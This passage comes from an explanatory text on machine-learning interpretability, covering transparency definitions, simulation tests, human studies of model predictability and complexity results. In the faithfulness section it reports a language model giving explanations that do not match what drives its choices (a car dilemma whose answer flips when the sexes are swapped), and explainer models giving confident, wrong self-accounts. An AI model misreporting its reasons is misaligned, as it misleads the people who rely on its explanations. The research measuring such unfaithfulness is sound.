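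Even correct labels might not be enough. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that if researchers split a model into the wrong parts, they can describe each part perfectly and still not explain the whole. They want interpretations to be compositional, so that the descriptions of the parts combine to give the behaviour of the whole model, and faithful to the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. They also want interpretations to be concise, so among those that meet the first two conditions closely enough, they prefer the shortest.

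For internal steps, Gauderis and colleagues require a description from which someone could reconstruct what each part does, because "a mathematical function" is a valid but useless description of any component. The rules for single weights don't meet this requirement, since knowing that a weight matters at the word "import" isn't enough to work out how it changes the prediction. Additive models easily meet all three conditions, because each curve is its own complete description and the parts combine by addition, which everyone understands. Gauderis and colleagues treat linear models and decision trees as the familiar cases where a complete interpretation is available. In a neural network, the effect of one part usually depends on what the others are doing, so an account of the 205 active subcomponents also has to cover how they work together.

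### Understanding the training instead

Lipton's remaining kind of transparency, algorithmic transparency, is about the training procedure. His example is again the linear model, because people can prove things about the outcome of training before they run it.

The proof depends on the shape of the error. Suppose a model predicts w·x, where w is its only weight, and is trained on two examples, in which the right answer is 2 when x = 1 and 3 when x = 2. The total squared error is (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)², or 5w² − 16w + 13. Plotted against w, this is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 1.6. A training algorithm that keeps taking small steps downhill will end up there from any starting point. With more weights, the error is still a bowl, but in more dimensions. As long as no feature is redundant, it has a single lowest point, even for datasets that nobody has collected yet. Lipton thinks this might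 give people some confidence in a system that retrains itself automatically on new data.

The landscape of a neural network is not a bowl, as the two-neuron network shows. Swapping its neurons, along with their weights, changes the parameters but none of the answers, so if one setting is the best possible, the other is too. On a bowl, the point halfway between two equally good settings is at least as good as either. Here, averaging the two settings gives both neurons the formula max(0, 0.75·x1) and a weight of −0.5 each in the score. The score is then never above −2, so the network answers "no" to everything. The landscape therefore has at least two valleys with a ridge between them, and a bigger network has many more valleys.

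Swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change a network's answers. But because its error surface isn't shaped like a bowl, the proof that training will reach a single best solution no longer applies, and nobody can say in advance where training will end. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the methods for training neural networks were demonstrably powerful, but that people didn't understand how they worked and couldn't guarantee that they would work on a new problem.

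Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that the training is the part of a neural network that people do understand. A programmer can write under 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students who are taught those lines come away with a meaningful grasp of them. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and every calculation, yet Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

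Lillicrap and Kording judge understanding by what it lets people do. Someone who knows a network's architecture, error measure and learning rule can change them to build a system for a different problem, while someone who has only the trained weights can do little except run the network on its existing task. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains learn and develop before trying to decode what adult brains have stored. They don't rule out that researchers will one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, but they note that nobody has one, partly because so much of what a network learns may be hard to compress.

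Lipton can be right, and so can Lillicrap and Kording, because they mean different things by understanding the training. Lillicrap and Kording mean knowing the instructions, while Lipton means knowing what following them will produce. The 100 lines of instructions are easy to read, but a reader learns very little from them about which network will result from training. Similarly, a person who has followed every step of one prediction can understand the procedure well without having a general idea of its results.

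Understanding the training would not have revealed the mistake about asthma. Logistic regression's training is as well understood as any, yet it learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The algorithm found the best fit to its data, as its designers had proved it would, but in those data asthmatic patients had received better care. Researchers found the mistake by reading the model. Knowing the training can explain how such a mistake got in once somebody has spotted it, but the same code would have produced a sound model from better data.

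More recently, some researchers have argued that the outcome of training will become predictable too. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept that the current understanding "remains primitive" and that people found most of today's training methods by trial and error. But they think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, since researchers know the equations and can record every weight at every step. They see several signs of a theory. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly, and others become tractable when treated as infinitely wide. Simple formulas called scaling laws help developers decide how to use their computing power. Researchers can carry training settings over from small models to large ones. Different networks also often behave alike, which suggests a common explanation.

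Simon and colleagues expect a theory that resembles mechanics in physics, and they call it learning mechanics. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking its molecules, and learning mechanics would likewise predict overall quantities, such as how well a network will perform after training, without accounting for each weight. Simon and colleagues say the theory shouldn't try to describe everything, since a map at the world's full resolution would be as big as the world.

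Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned the comparison with a gas. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth, so averages that describe a gas well may miss what matters in a brain. They were objecting to the hope for a compact description of a working brain that could itself do what the brain does, which learning mechanics does not aim to provide. If learning mechanics succeeds, it would give developers much of what Lipton wanted from algorithmic transparency, which is grounds for expecting training to work on a problem they haven't tried. Those grounds would be accurate predictions of typical behaviour, rather than the proof available for Lipton's linear model. A refused applicant still could not use it to find out why the model turned them down. Simon and colleagues leave the study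 of particular mechanisms to interpretability research, which they compare to biology, and they compare their own work to physics.

Some writers define algorithmic transparency differently. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to understand the procedure a model goes through to produce its output. Their example is the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts by finding the most similar known case and giving the new case the same label, and which has hardly any training to understand. A few lines later, they deny neural networks algorithmic transparency partly because the training can only approximate a solution, which is Lipton's reason. A reader who finds a model described as algorithmically transparent therefore has to check whether the writer means its training or its prediction procedure.

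### Whether the levels nest

Belle and Papantonis call simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency the first, second and third levels of transparency. In their scheme, a linear model with a few readable features is simulatable. With too many features, it is only decomposable, and if people need mathematical tools to analyse the features and their interactions, it is only algorithmically transparent. This suggests that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

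Under Lipton's definitions, they don't. The table below applies all three to models that differ in size, in what their inputs mean and in how they were trained. The times again assume five seconds per step, counting a look-up on a curve as one step and the addition that follows as another.

| Model | Time to follow one prediction by hand | Do the parts have meanings? | Can anyone prove where training ends? |
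|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin's arrest rules | Seconds | Yes | Yes, at the best-scoring list |
| Two-neuron network with unlabelled inputs | Under a minute | No | No |
| Pneumonia model, 56 terms | About 10 minutes | Yes | No |
| Readmission model, 4,456 terms | About 12 hours | Yes | No |
| Linear regression on 10,000 unlabelled columns | About 28 hours | No | Yes, at the lowest error |
| Dense language model | Out of reach | For almost none of its weights | No |

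A model can meet a stricter standard and fail a looser one. A person can follow the whole two-neuron network, but if x1 and x2 are anonymous columns, none of its weights has an intuitive explanation. It isn't algorithmically transparent either, because its error has more than one local minimum. All the terms of the pneumonia model are readable, but it isn't algorithmically transparent. Caruana and colleagues fitted it to 100 random resamples of the patients and combined the results, so another run would give slightly different curves, and they have no proof of a unique solution.

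The readmission model, which predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days, is hard to follow as a whole even though its parts are readable. It has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, and each term is as easy to read as the asthma term. Caruana and colleagues concede that experts can't carefully examine so many terms, so they sort them by how much each contributes to a particular patient's risk. For one patient, whose predicted chance of returning was 93%, the largest contributions came from the number of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the previous 12 months. Usually fewer than 100 terms matter much for any one patient, so a doctor can get a good idea of why the model made its prediction without adding up all of them. Caruana and colleagues go further and say that people can fully understand the model as a whole. That is harder to accept, since nobody is likely to read thousands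 of graphs, and another problem like the asthma one could easily be in a graph that nobody looked at.

The standards can still be nested if their definitions change. Murdoch and colleagues require a person to reason about the model's decision-making as well as carry it out, and it is hard to reason about x1 without knowing what x1 is. On that reading, the two-neuron network isn't simulatable, and every simulatable model has meaningful inputs. Simulatability then depends on more than the calculation. If someone replaced "age" and "prior offences" in Rudin's rules with "column 1" and "column 2", a person could still apply them in seconds and get the same answers, but the rules would no longer be simulatable. The link between simulatability and algorithmic transparency is easier to keep, because on Belle and Papantonis's definition anyone who can carry out a prediction already understands the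 procedure that produces it. On Lipton's definition, the two-neuron network would still be a counterexample.

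## The other meaning of the word: predicting what a model will say

Lipton's three kinds of transparency all require someone to look at the model or its training, but a simulation test requires neither. It measures only whether a person can predict the model's output, which they may do by arithmetic, by remembering similar cases or by a rule of thumb.

People who hold this view can point to the linear model, which most people consider easy to interpret. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) argues that this is because a person can form a mental model of it and so predict its output for any input. If so, simple workings matter only because they make prediction possible, and a huge neural network that people could predict equally well would be equally interpretable.

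### How the test developed

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their program summarises a large collection of images by picking out typical examples (prototypes) and unusual ones (criticisms). To test it, they showed people six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new picture belonged to. People chose correctly 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, and 56% of the time with the raw images. They were fastest with prototypes alone, at about a minute per question, but their accuracy fell to 75%. Only four people took part, and Jitkrittum (2017) listed the small number among the open questions in a reading-group talk with the same title as the paper.

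"Efficiently" corresponds to Lipton's "reasonable time". But the participants sorted pictures into groups and had no trained model's predictions to match.

A year later, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests that do involve a model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If a spam filter lets a scam through, the right answer is "not spam". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what input change would make the model give a different one. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such tests to work the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. Researchers could then directly compare a decision tree with a written explanation of a neural network.

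In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal gave "simulatable" its newer meaning, that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They also changed the counterfactual test by showing people an edited input and asking what the model would output for it, rather than asking people to invent a change. This version is easier to run on a large scale.

Hase and Bansal noticed that forward simulation can be trivially easy. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a small linear model to a black box's behaviour around one input. It also displays a predicted probability for that input, so anyone who sees the explanation can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanations, and required a guess on every input so that nobody could skip cases an explanation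 didn't cover. They chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise, a person could score well on an accurate model by answering the original question correctly and ignoring the model.

### How to score a test

The basic score is the share of inputs on which the person's guess equals the model's output. To isolate what an explanation contributes, researchers subtract the score without it:

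effect of the explanation = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

In an invented example, a participant has seen a few of the two-neuron network's answers but not its equations, and suspects that the network answers "yes" when x1 and x2 add up to 4 or more. The participant guesses the answers for eight inputs, receives the explanation "the answer is usually yes when x2 is 2 or more", and guesses again.

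| x1, x2 | Network's answer | Guess without explanation | Guess with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3, 1 | no | yes | no |
| 0, 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4, 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 2, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | no | no | no |
| 2, 0 | no | no | no |
| 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct guesses | | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 87.5%, so the effect is 37.5 percentage points. The remaining mistake is at (4, 2), where the first neuron subtracts 4 from the score. The explanation doesn't mention x1, so the participant had no way to predict this.

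A participant who had guessed seven of the eight correctly without help could have gained at most 12.5 points. To allow for this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the effect by the largest possible improvement:

normalised effect = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example this is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, so the explanation removed three quarters of the mistakes. A value of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it misled people.

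The result also depends heavily on which inputs the tester picks. If the inputs had been (5, 2), (6, 2) and (6, 3), the network would have answered "no" every time, and the same explanation would have led to three wrong guesses. Mayne and colleagues say that the validity of any such evaluation depends on this choice. They compare each case with real cases from the same dataset that differ in at most two features, because random edits often produce inputs that make no sense.

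### What people could predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before they saw explanations, their accuracy was about 63% on the reviews and 71% on the incomes.

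Of the five explanation methods, only LIME had a clear effect on the income predictions, raising accuracy by about 11 points. None had a clear effect on the reviews, where accuracy changed by −2 to +4 points. A method that showed a similar known example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by nearly 10 points but didn't help on forward tests. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

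One of the edited reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The network had classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for words that are enough to fix a prediction, picked out that one word. The edited sentence replaced it with "teary" and made two other changes, and the network classified the result as negative. The explanation applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help anyone predict the new output.

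The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had given its answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. This is a good reason to run simulation tests, since a developer who relied only on ratings could easily choose an explanation that doesn't help users predict the system's answers.

### Why prediction is an attractive standard

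The test works on models of any size and doesn't require their parameters, so outsiders can apply it to closed models. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the largest possible improvement.

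The test also caught false explanations without anyone looking inside a model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on the explanation would have wrongly predicted that it would continue. Among the models that Mayne and colleagues list, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models.

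A model's supervisor may need only to predict what it will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of explaining a language model's refusals by the rule that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If this explanation is true, a supervisor can predict that the model will refuse to discuss the history of the atomic bomb but will help someone who asks about explosives in other words. The rule is bad, but knowing it lets the supervisor predict the model's mistakes.

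Perhaps the strongest argument for the simulation test is that it doesn't assume which models are clear. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, and then look for the best model in that class. Nobody could then tell whether all the models in a class were equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few examples. A simulation test can compare any of them on one scale, and an unwieldy decision tree might do badly.

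The drawback is that the score measures more than the model. It also depends on the explanation, the test inputs and the person guessing.

### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use programs to do the guessing. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a trained program that ranked LIME, Anchor and no explanation in the same order as Hase and Bansal's participants had, although it was far more accurate than they were. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models instead. They ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and other settings with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars. They say this approximates studies with people but does not replace them.

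In September 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated and extended the ConSim experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, and found that the language models could often predict the tested model's output without using the explanations. The language models could do the tasks themselves, such as telling a dentist's biography from a surgeon's. Given the task and the names of the possible answers, but no examples or explanations, they matched the tested model's output more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Always giving the correct answer would have matched only 50% of the time, because the tested model was wrong on half of the inputs. To reach 70%, the language models must also have matched at least 40% of its mistakes, perhaps because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations produced only small gains.

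Replacing the answers' names with labels such as "Class 1" was supposed to prevent this. But Poché and colleagues wrote an "explanation" that only gave the real name behind each label, with no information about how the tested model worked, and it scored higher than every genuine method. Their guessers had at most 15 billion parameters and used no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. The results also don't prove that the guessers made no use of the explanations. They recommend including more of the tested model's mistakes and always checking the score of an explanation that only leaks the labels.

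*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from language models that researchers had trained to explain their own behaviour. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They helped weak guessers, but strong guessers believed them and did worse than they would have alone. The same explanation can therefore look useful or harmful, depending on who is guessing.

### A formal version

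*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) expresses correct prediction as an equation. Suppose a model receives two numbers about a printed digit that is always 0 or 1. The first number indicates whether the digit is a 1, and the second indicates whether it is black. The model outputs 1 if the digit is even.

For the input (0, 0), a person can get an answer in two ways. They can run the model, which outputs 1, and translate that as "even". Or they can first translate the input as "not a one, not black", reason that the digit must be a zero, and conclude that it is even. If the two routes give the same answer for every possible input, the model has what Barbiero and colleagues call inference equivariance for that person. With m for the model and h for the person's mental model, the condition is:

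h(translated input) = translation of m(input), for every input

The translation also has to be right. Someone who translated both 0 and 1 in the first position as "it is a one" would get wrong answers even if their reasoning were sound.

An earlier paper, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), concludes that any model is interpretable in principle, since some mental model and translation would satisfy the equation, but a given person may not have them. It also concludes that interpretability comes in degrees, because the equation may hold for some inputs and fail for others. For example, the imaginary participant's rule about x2 satisfies it for seven of the eight inputs in the table. A simulation test in effect uses a sample to estimate the share of inputs for which the equation holds.

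Proving that it holds for every image is harder. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Checking only a sample doesn't rule out exceptions among the rest.

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that being able to predict a model's output is necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. They add three conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same when the model or its description changes. They also call inference equivariance a symmetry.

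**Information invariance** reduces the number of cases a person has to check. It requires that a much smaller summary can replace the input without losing anything that matters for the prediction. If ten yes/no facts are enough to classify an image, there are only 1,024 combinations to check. But this covers only the step from the facts to the answer. The step that extracts the facts from the pixels may be a neural network, which people would have to trust or check separately.

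**Concept-closure invariance** requires the words a person uses to refer to the same things as the model's variables. For example, "noir" is a good French translation of "black" because both words apply to the same objects, but "un" isn't. Barbiero and colleagues use this condition to explain why a decision tree that asks about single pixels isn't interpretable, even though decision trees are usually considered easy to understand.

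**Structural invariance** requires the model to have a form that the person can reason with. Suppose a model predicts "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce the model. In any weighted sum, the scores for "both off" and "both on" add up to the same total as the scores for the two cases with one switch on. But the scores must be low when the switches match and high when they differ, so the totals can't be equal. A researcher who can also use a max step can reproduce the model with x1 + x2 − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is 0 when the switches match and 1 when they differ. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

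This example shows that a model's form affects who can predict it. It is weaker support for the claim that prediction isn't enough, since the student fails at prediction too. Barbiero and colleagues make that claim because many models can pass the prediction condition without having the properties a user needs. In medical risk scoring, for example, they consider monotonicity essential, meaning that a given factor must always push the risk in the same direction. A doctor might correctly predict a neural network's output for every patient in a test and still have no assurance that it would behave this way for the next patient.

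Structural invariance differs from Lipton's standard, though the two sound similar. The properties that Barbiero and colleagues mention, such as being linear or monotonic, describe how the output varies with the input. If a network with a billion weights computed a weighted sum of three readable facts, it would have the right form for the student, but nobody could work through its calculations by hand.

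## Whether following a calculation brings prediction or understanding

A person who can work through a model's whole forward pass can always predict its output, because the last step of the calculation produces it. People can therefore get a perfect score on a forward simulation test of any model with model-level simulatability, if they have enough time and make no mistakes.

Being able to predict a model's output doesn't mean a person can follow its calculation. Almost anyone can predict that a large language model will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, without carrying out any of the calculation. People can also find shortcuts during a test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people predicted how a simulated AI would classify lines on a chart, with the supposedly important part highlighted. A participant could do well by learning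 which highlighted shape went with which class, without understanding the rule behind it.

A person who can run a model can pass any test that requires giving its output, including Hase and Bansal's version with edited inputs, because the person can run the model on the edited input. But in Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual test, the person must identify which change would make the model give a different output. A single run doesn't show this, and the person may have to try many changes before one works.

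When a model serves as its own explanation, a simulation test also measures model-level simulatability. For example, researchers might give someone a decision tree and ask for its output on a new case. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) uses decision trees and logistic regression as their own explanations, so an inaccurate explanation can't be the cause of a misunderstanding. Even then, a right answer doesn't prove that the person calculated it, since they may have estimated it.

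### What one run leaves out

The two-neuron network shows how little one run can reveal. The table keeps x2 at 2 and changes only x1.

| x1 | h1 | h2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | no |

Suppose someone has worked through only the case x1 = 1. They saw the second neuron add half of x1 to the score and the first neuron add nothing, so they might reasonably conclude that raising x1 raises the score. This is right for x1 = 2, where the score rises to 1, but at x1 = 3 the score drops to −0.5 and the answer flips to "no". The first neuron affects the score only when x1 is greater than x2, so the case x1 = 1 did not show its effect.

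Someone who has the equations can run the network again for x1 = 3 and get the right answer in nine steps. To know in advance what will happen, they need to rearrange the equations. If neither input is negative, the whole network reduces to two cases:

- If x1 is no greater than x2, the score is x2 + 0.5·x1 − 2.
- Otherwise, the score is 3·x2 − 1.5·x1 − 2.

So increasing x1 helps until x1 reaches x2, and then hurts three times as fast. Working this out takes some algebra that isn't needed to run the network.

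Linear models don't have this problem. In the amusement-park model, an extra hour adds half a euro no matter how long the visit is, so a visitor who has worked out one price can easily work out the others. A decision tree falls in between, because one run covers only a single path, but the person can see the other branches and follow them when the input changes.

### What people managed by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested both abilities on people. They recruited 1,000 participants online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The models had between two and five inputs, labelled only with letters so nobody could use knowledge of the subject. For the logistic regression and the neural network, the page set out every multiplication and addition with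 a blank for the result, so people needed only arithmetic. For the final formula, the instructions suggested using Google's search bar as a calculator.

After each calculation, the participants had to say what the model would answer if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier numbers but had no blanks for redoing the sums. The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing at random and assuming the answer stayed the same would each be right half the time on either task. They analysed the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

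| Model | Correct calculation | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did equally well on both tasks with the tree, probably because they could trace the new path on the diagram. With the neural network, they did no better than chance when the input was changed.

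Slack and colleagues conclude that people could simulate all three models because they beat chance on every calculation, but that is a low bar. If everyone who couldn't complete the calculation tossed a coin, the neural network's score of 60% would mean that only about 20% of people had completed it, and half of the other 80% had guessed right. The same arithmetic gives about 27% for logistic regression and 54% for the tree. The assumption is crude, but the estimate suggests that most participants failed to work through the neural network even with every step laid out for them.

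Of the 556 people who got the neural network's calculation right, 337 (61%) were also right about the changed input, compared with 162 (43%) of the 374 who got it wrong (last column of the table). Careful people probably do better at both tasks, so following the calculation may explain only part of the difference. Nearly four in ten of those who followed it correctly were still wrong about a slightly different input. For the tree, 83% of those who followed the first path correctly also got the second answer right.

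Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that would work for any model, so they counted the arithmetic and yes/no operations a program performs on an input. Their counts are higher than a person's would be, because each question in a tree counts as three operations. The program fetches a value, checks whether it has reached the end of the tree and makes the comparison. A path with five questions takes 17 operations, and a path with ten takes 32.

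People took longer when a model needed more operations. Some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network, and Slack and colleagues suspect that they kept going because they feared losing their $3.50 pay. Accuracy fell as the operation count rose for trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because their counts varied less or because some people never understood the task. Slack and colleagues also cite six experiments by Isaac Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complicated rule sets slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy.

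People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, so Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. But they didn't test other types of model at that size, so it is unclear whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the failures. By their count, a path of 32 questions in a decision tree takes 98 operations, and answering 32 yes/no questions is much easier than doing 98 sums with decimals. A single limit for all models therefore seems unlikely.

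However, there has to be some limit to how much arithmetic a person can do reliably, because mistakes add up. A person who makes a mistake in 1% of steps will finish nine steps without one about 91% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

### Seeing the calculation and judging the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model:

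price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, the researchers split 1,250 people into five groups. Two groups had this model, and two had a version that used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For each version, one group saw the weights and the other didn't. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same prediction after rounding, so differences between the groups came from how the model looked.

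Participants first practised on ten apartments. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The people who saw the two-feature model's weights were much better than the other groups at guessing its predictions. One would expect this from Lipton's standard, since calculating the exact prediction takes only two multiplications and two additions or subtractions.

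The people who saw all eight weights did worst, with guesses further off than those of people who had seen only the model's predictions for the practice apartments. They could have calculated the exact prediction with eight multiplications, which would have taken a couple of minutes with a calculator, but presumably few people did them all. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment. The result suggests that showing people a calculation they could follow but don't can be worse than showing them none, perhaps because the numbers distract them.

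Being able to predict the model also didn't help people use it. For ordinary apartments, the model's estimates were better than the participants' own, so people should have followed it closely. Those who saw the two weights followed their model no more closely than those who couldn't see inside the eight-feature model. They reported trusting its predictions more, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

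The researchers also included an apartment whose price the model got badly wrong. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which the researchers rounded to $1.5 million. The apartment was made up, but one that small could hardly be worth that much, even with three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who didn't. In a later version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, those who saw the two-feature model's weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

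The people who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. Their own estimates were closer to a sensible price, perhaps because the low guess was still on the screen and pulled them down. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) separates knowing what a model predicts, which forward simulation measures, from knowing where the model is wrong. On this apartment, the people who knew more about the model's predictions did less to correct its error.

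Three more experiments tested this result. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants, and the findings were much the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model, then revised their estimates. Those who saw the weights were now as good at correcting the model's errors as those who didn't. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but with it the researchers found no significant difference.

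So the harm probably came from how the model was presented to people, and a warning or a different order of steps can remove it. The finding is also limited to one kind of model and one kind of decision, tested on members of the public rather than experts. The closest to a replication is the second experiment, which was by the same team. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also compares visible and hidden models, but it isn't a replication because it examines whether people choose to rely on the model's predictions.

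Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still think that visible weights are valuable, partly because they used the weights to design the trap. They saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and invented apartments to exploit this. The participants could see the same weight, but they were estimating prices and weren't looking for flaws. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma problem in much the same way, by reading the model with its possible mistakes in mind.

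### Questions that are harder than running the model

"What if" questions can be hard for computers as well as people. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, linear models and neural networks by how long a computer needs, in the worst case, to answer various questions about them. All the models take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer.

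Running any of the three models is quick, because a computer only has to go through the model once. Finding the smallest change that flips the answer is a different task. Suppose a linear model approves an applicant if 4a + 3b + 2c − 5 is at least zero, where a, b and c are facts that are each 1 if true and 0 if false. An applicant for whom all three facts are true scores 4 and is approved. To find the smallest change that leads to a refusal, a person can remove the facts one at a time, starting with the largest weight. Without a, the score is 0, and the applicant is still approved. Without a and b, it is −3, so the smallest change involves two facts. This method always works, because removing a fact lowers the score by the same amount whatever the other facts are.

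In a neural network, the effect of one change depends on the others, as x1's effect depended on x2 in the two-neuron network, so there may be no better method than trying combinations. There are about 17 trillion ways to change ten inputs out of 100. Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed change by running the model again, but nobody knows a method that finds the smallest change quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

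Barceló and colleagues also studied sufficient reasons, which are sets of facts about an input that determine the model's output, whatever the rest of the input is. In their example, a journal's system rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. If the system is a neural network, a computer may have to rule out exceptions among all possible papers with those two features to confirm that they are sufficient.

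| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output for this input? | Quick | Quick | Quick |
| What is the smallest change that flips it? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Do these facts settle the output? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Quick | Harder still |
| If some facts are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? | Quick | Hard | Hard |

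Here "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means that nobody knows a method that achieves this in every case. Neural networks are never easier than the other models and are usually harder. This fits the common belief that neural networks are less interpretable, but the reason is unrelated to the forward pass.

In the table, trees and linear models are each easier on one question, so neither ranks above the other. The linear model's difficulty with counting goes away if its weights are small whole numbers, as in the scoring systems that Rudin recommends. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, under some technical assumptions, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

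These results concern the worst case, so they don't prove that any particular network is hard to analyse. The two-neuron network isn't, because two short formulas describe it completely. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure of interpretability is definitive, since it refers to computers and most definitions refer to people. Even the questions that a computer can answer quickly could take a person a long time. In the ten-level tree, for example, their method for finding the smallest change works through all the tree's 1,023 questions from the bottom up.

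### Carrying out steps without understanding them

Some critics think that following a calculation without mistakes doesn't amount to understanding it. Selbst and Barocas (2018) call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that they "defy practical inspection and resist comprehension". Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues quote this definition in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) and add that transparency can simply mean handing over information as it is, and that making it understandable may take more work.

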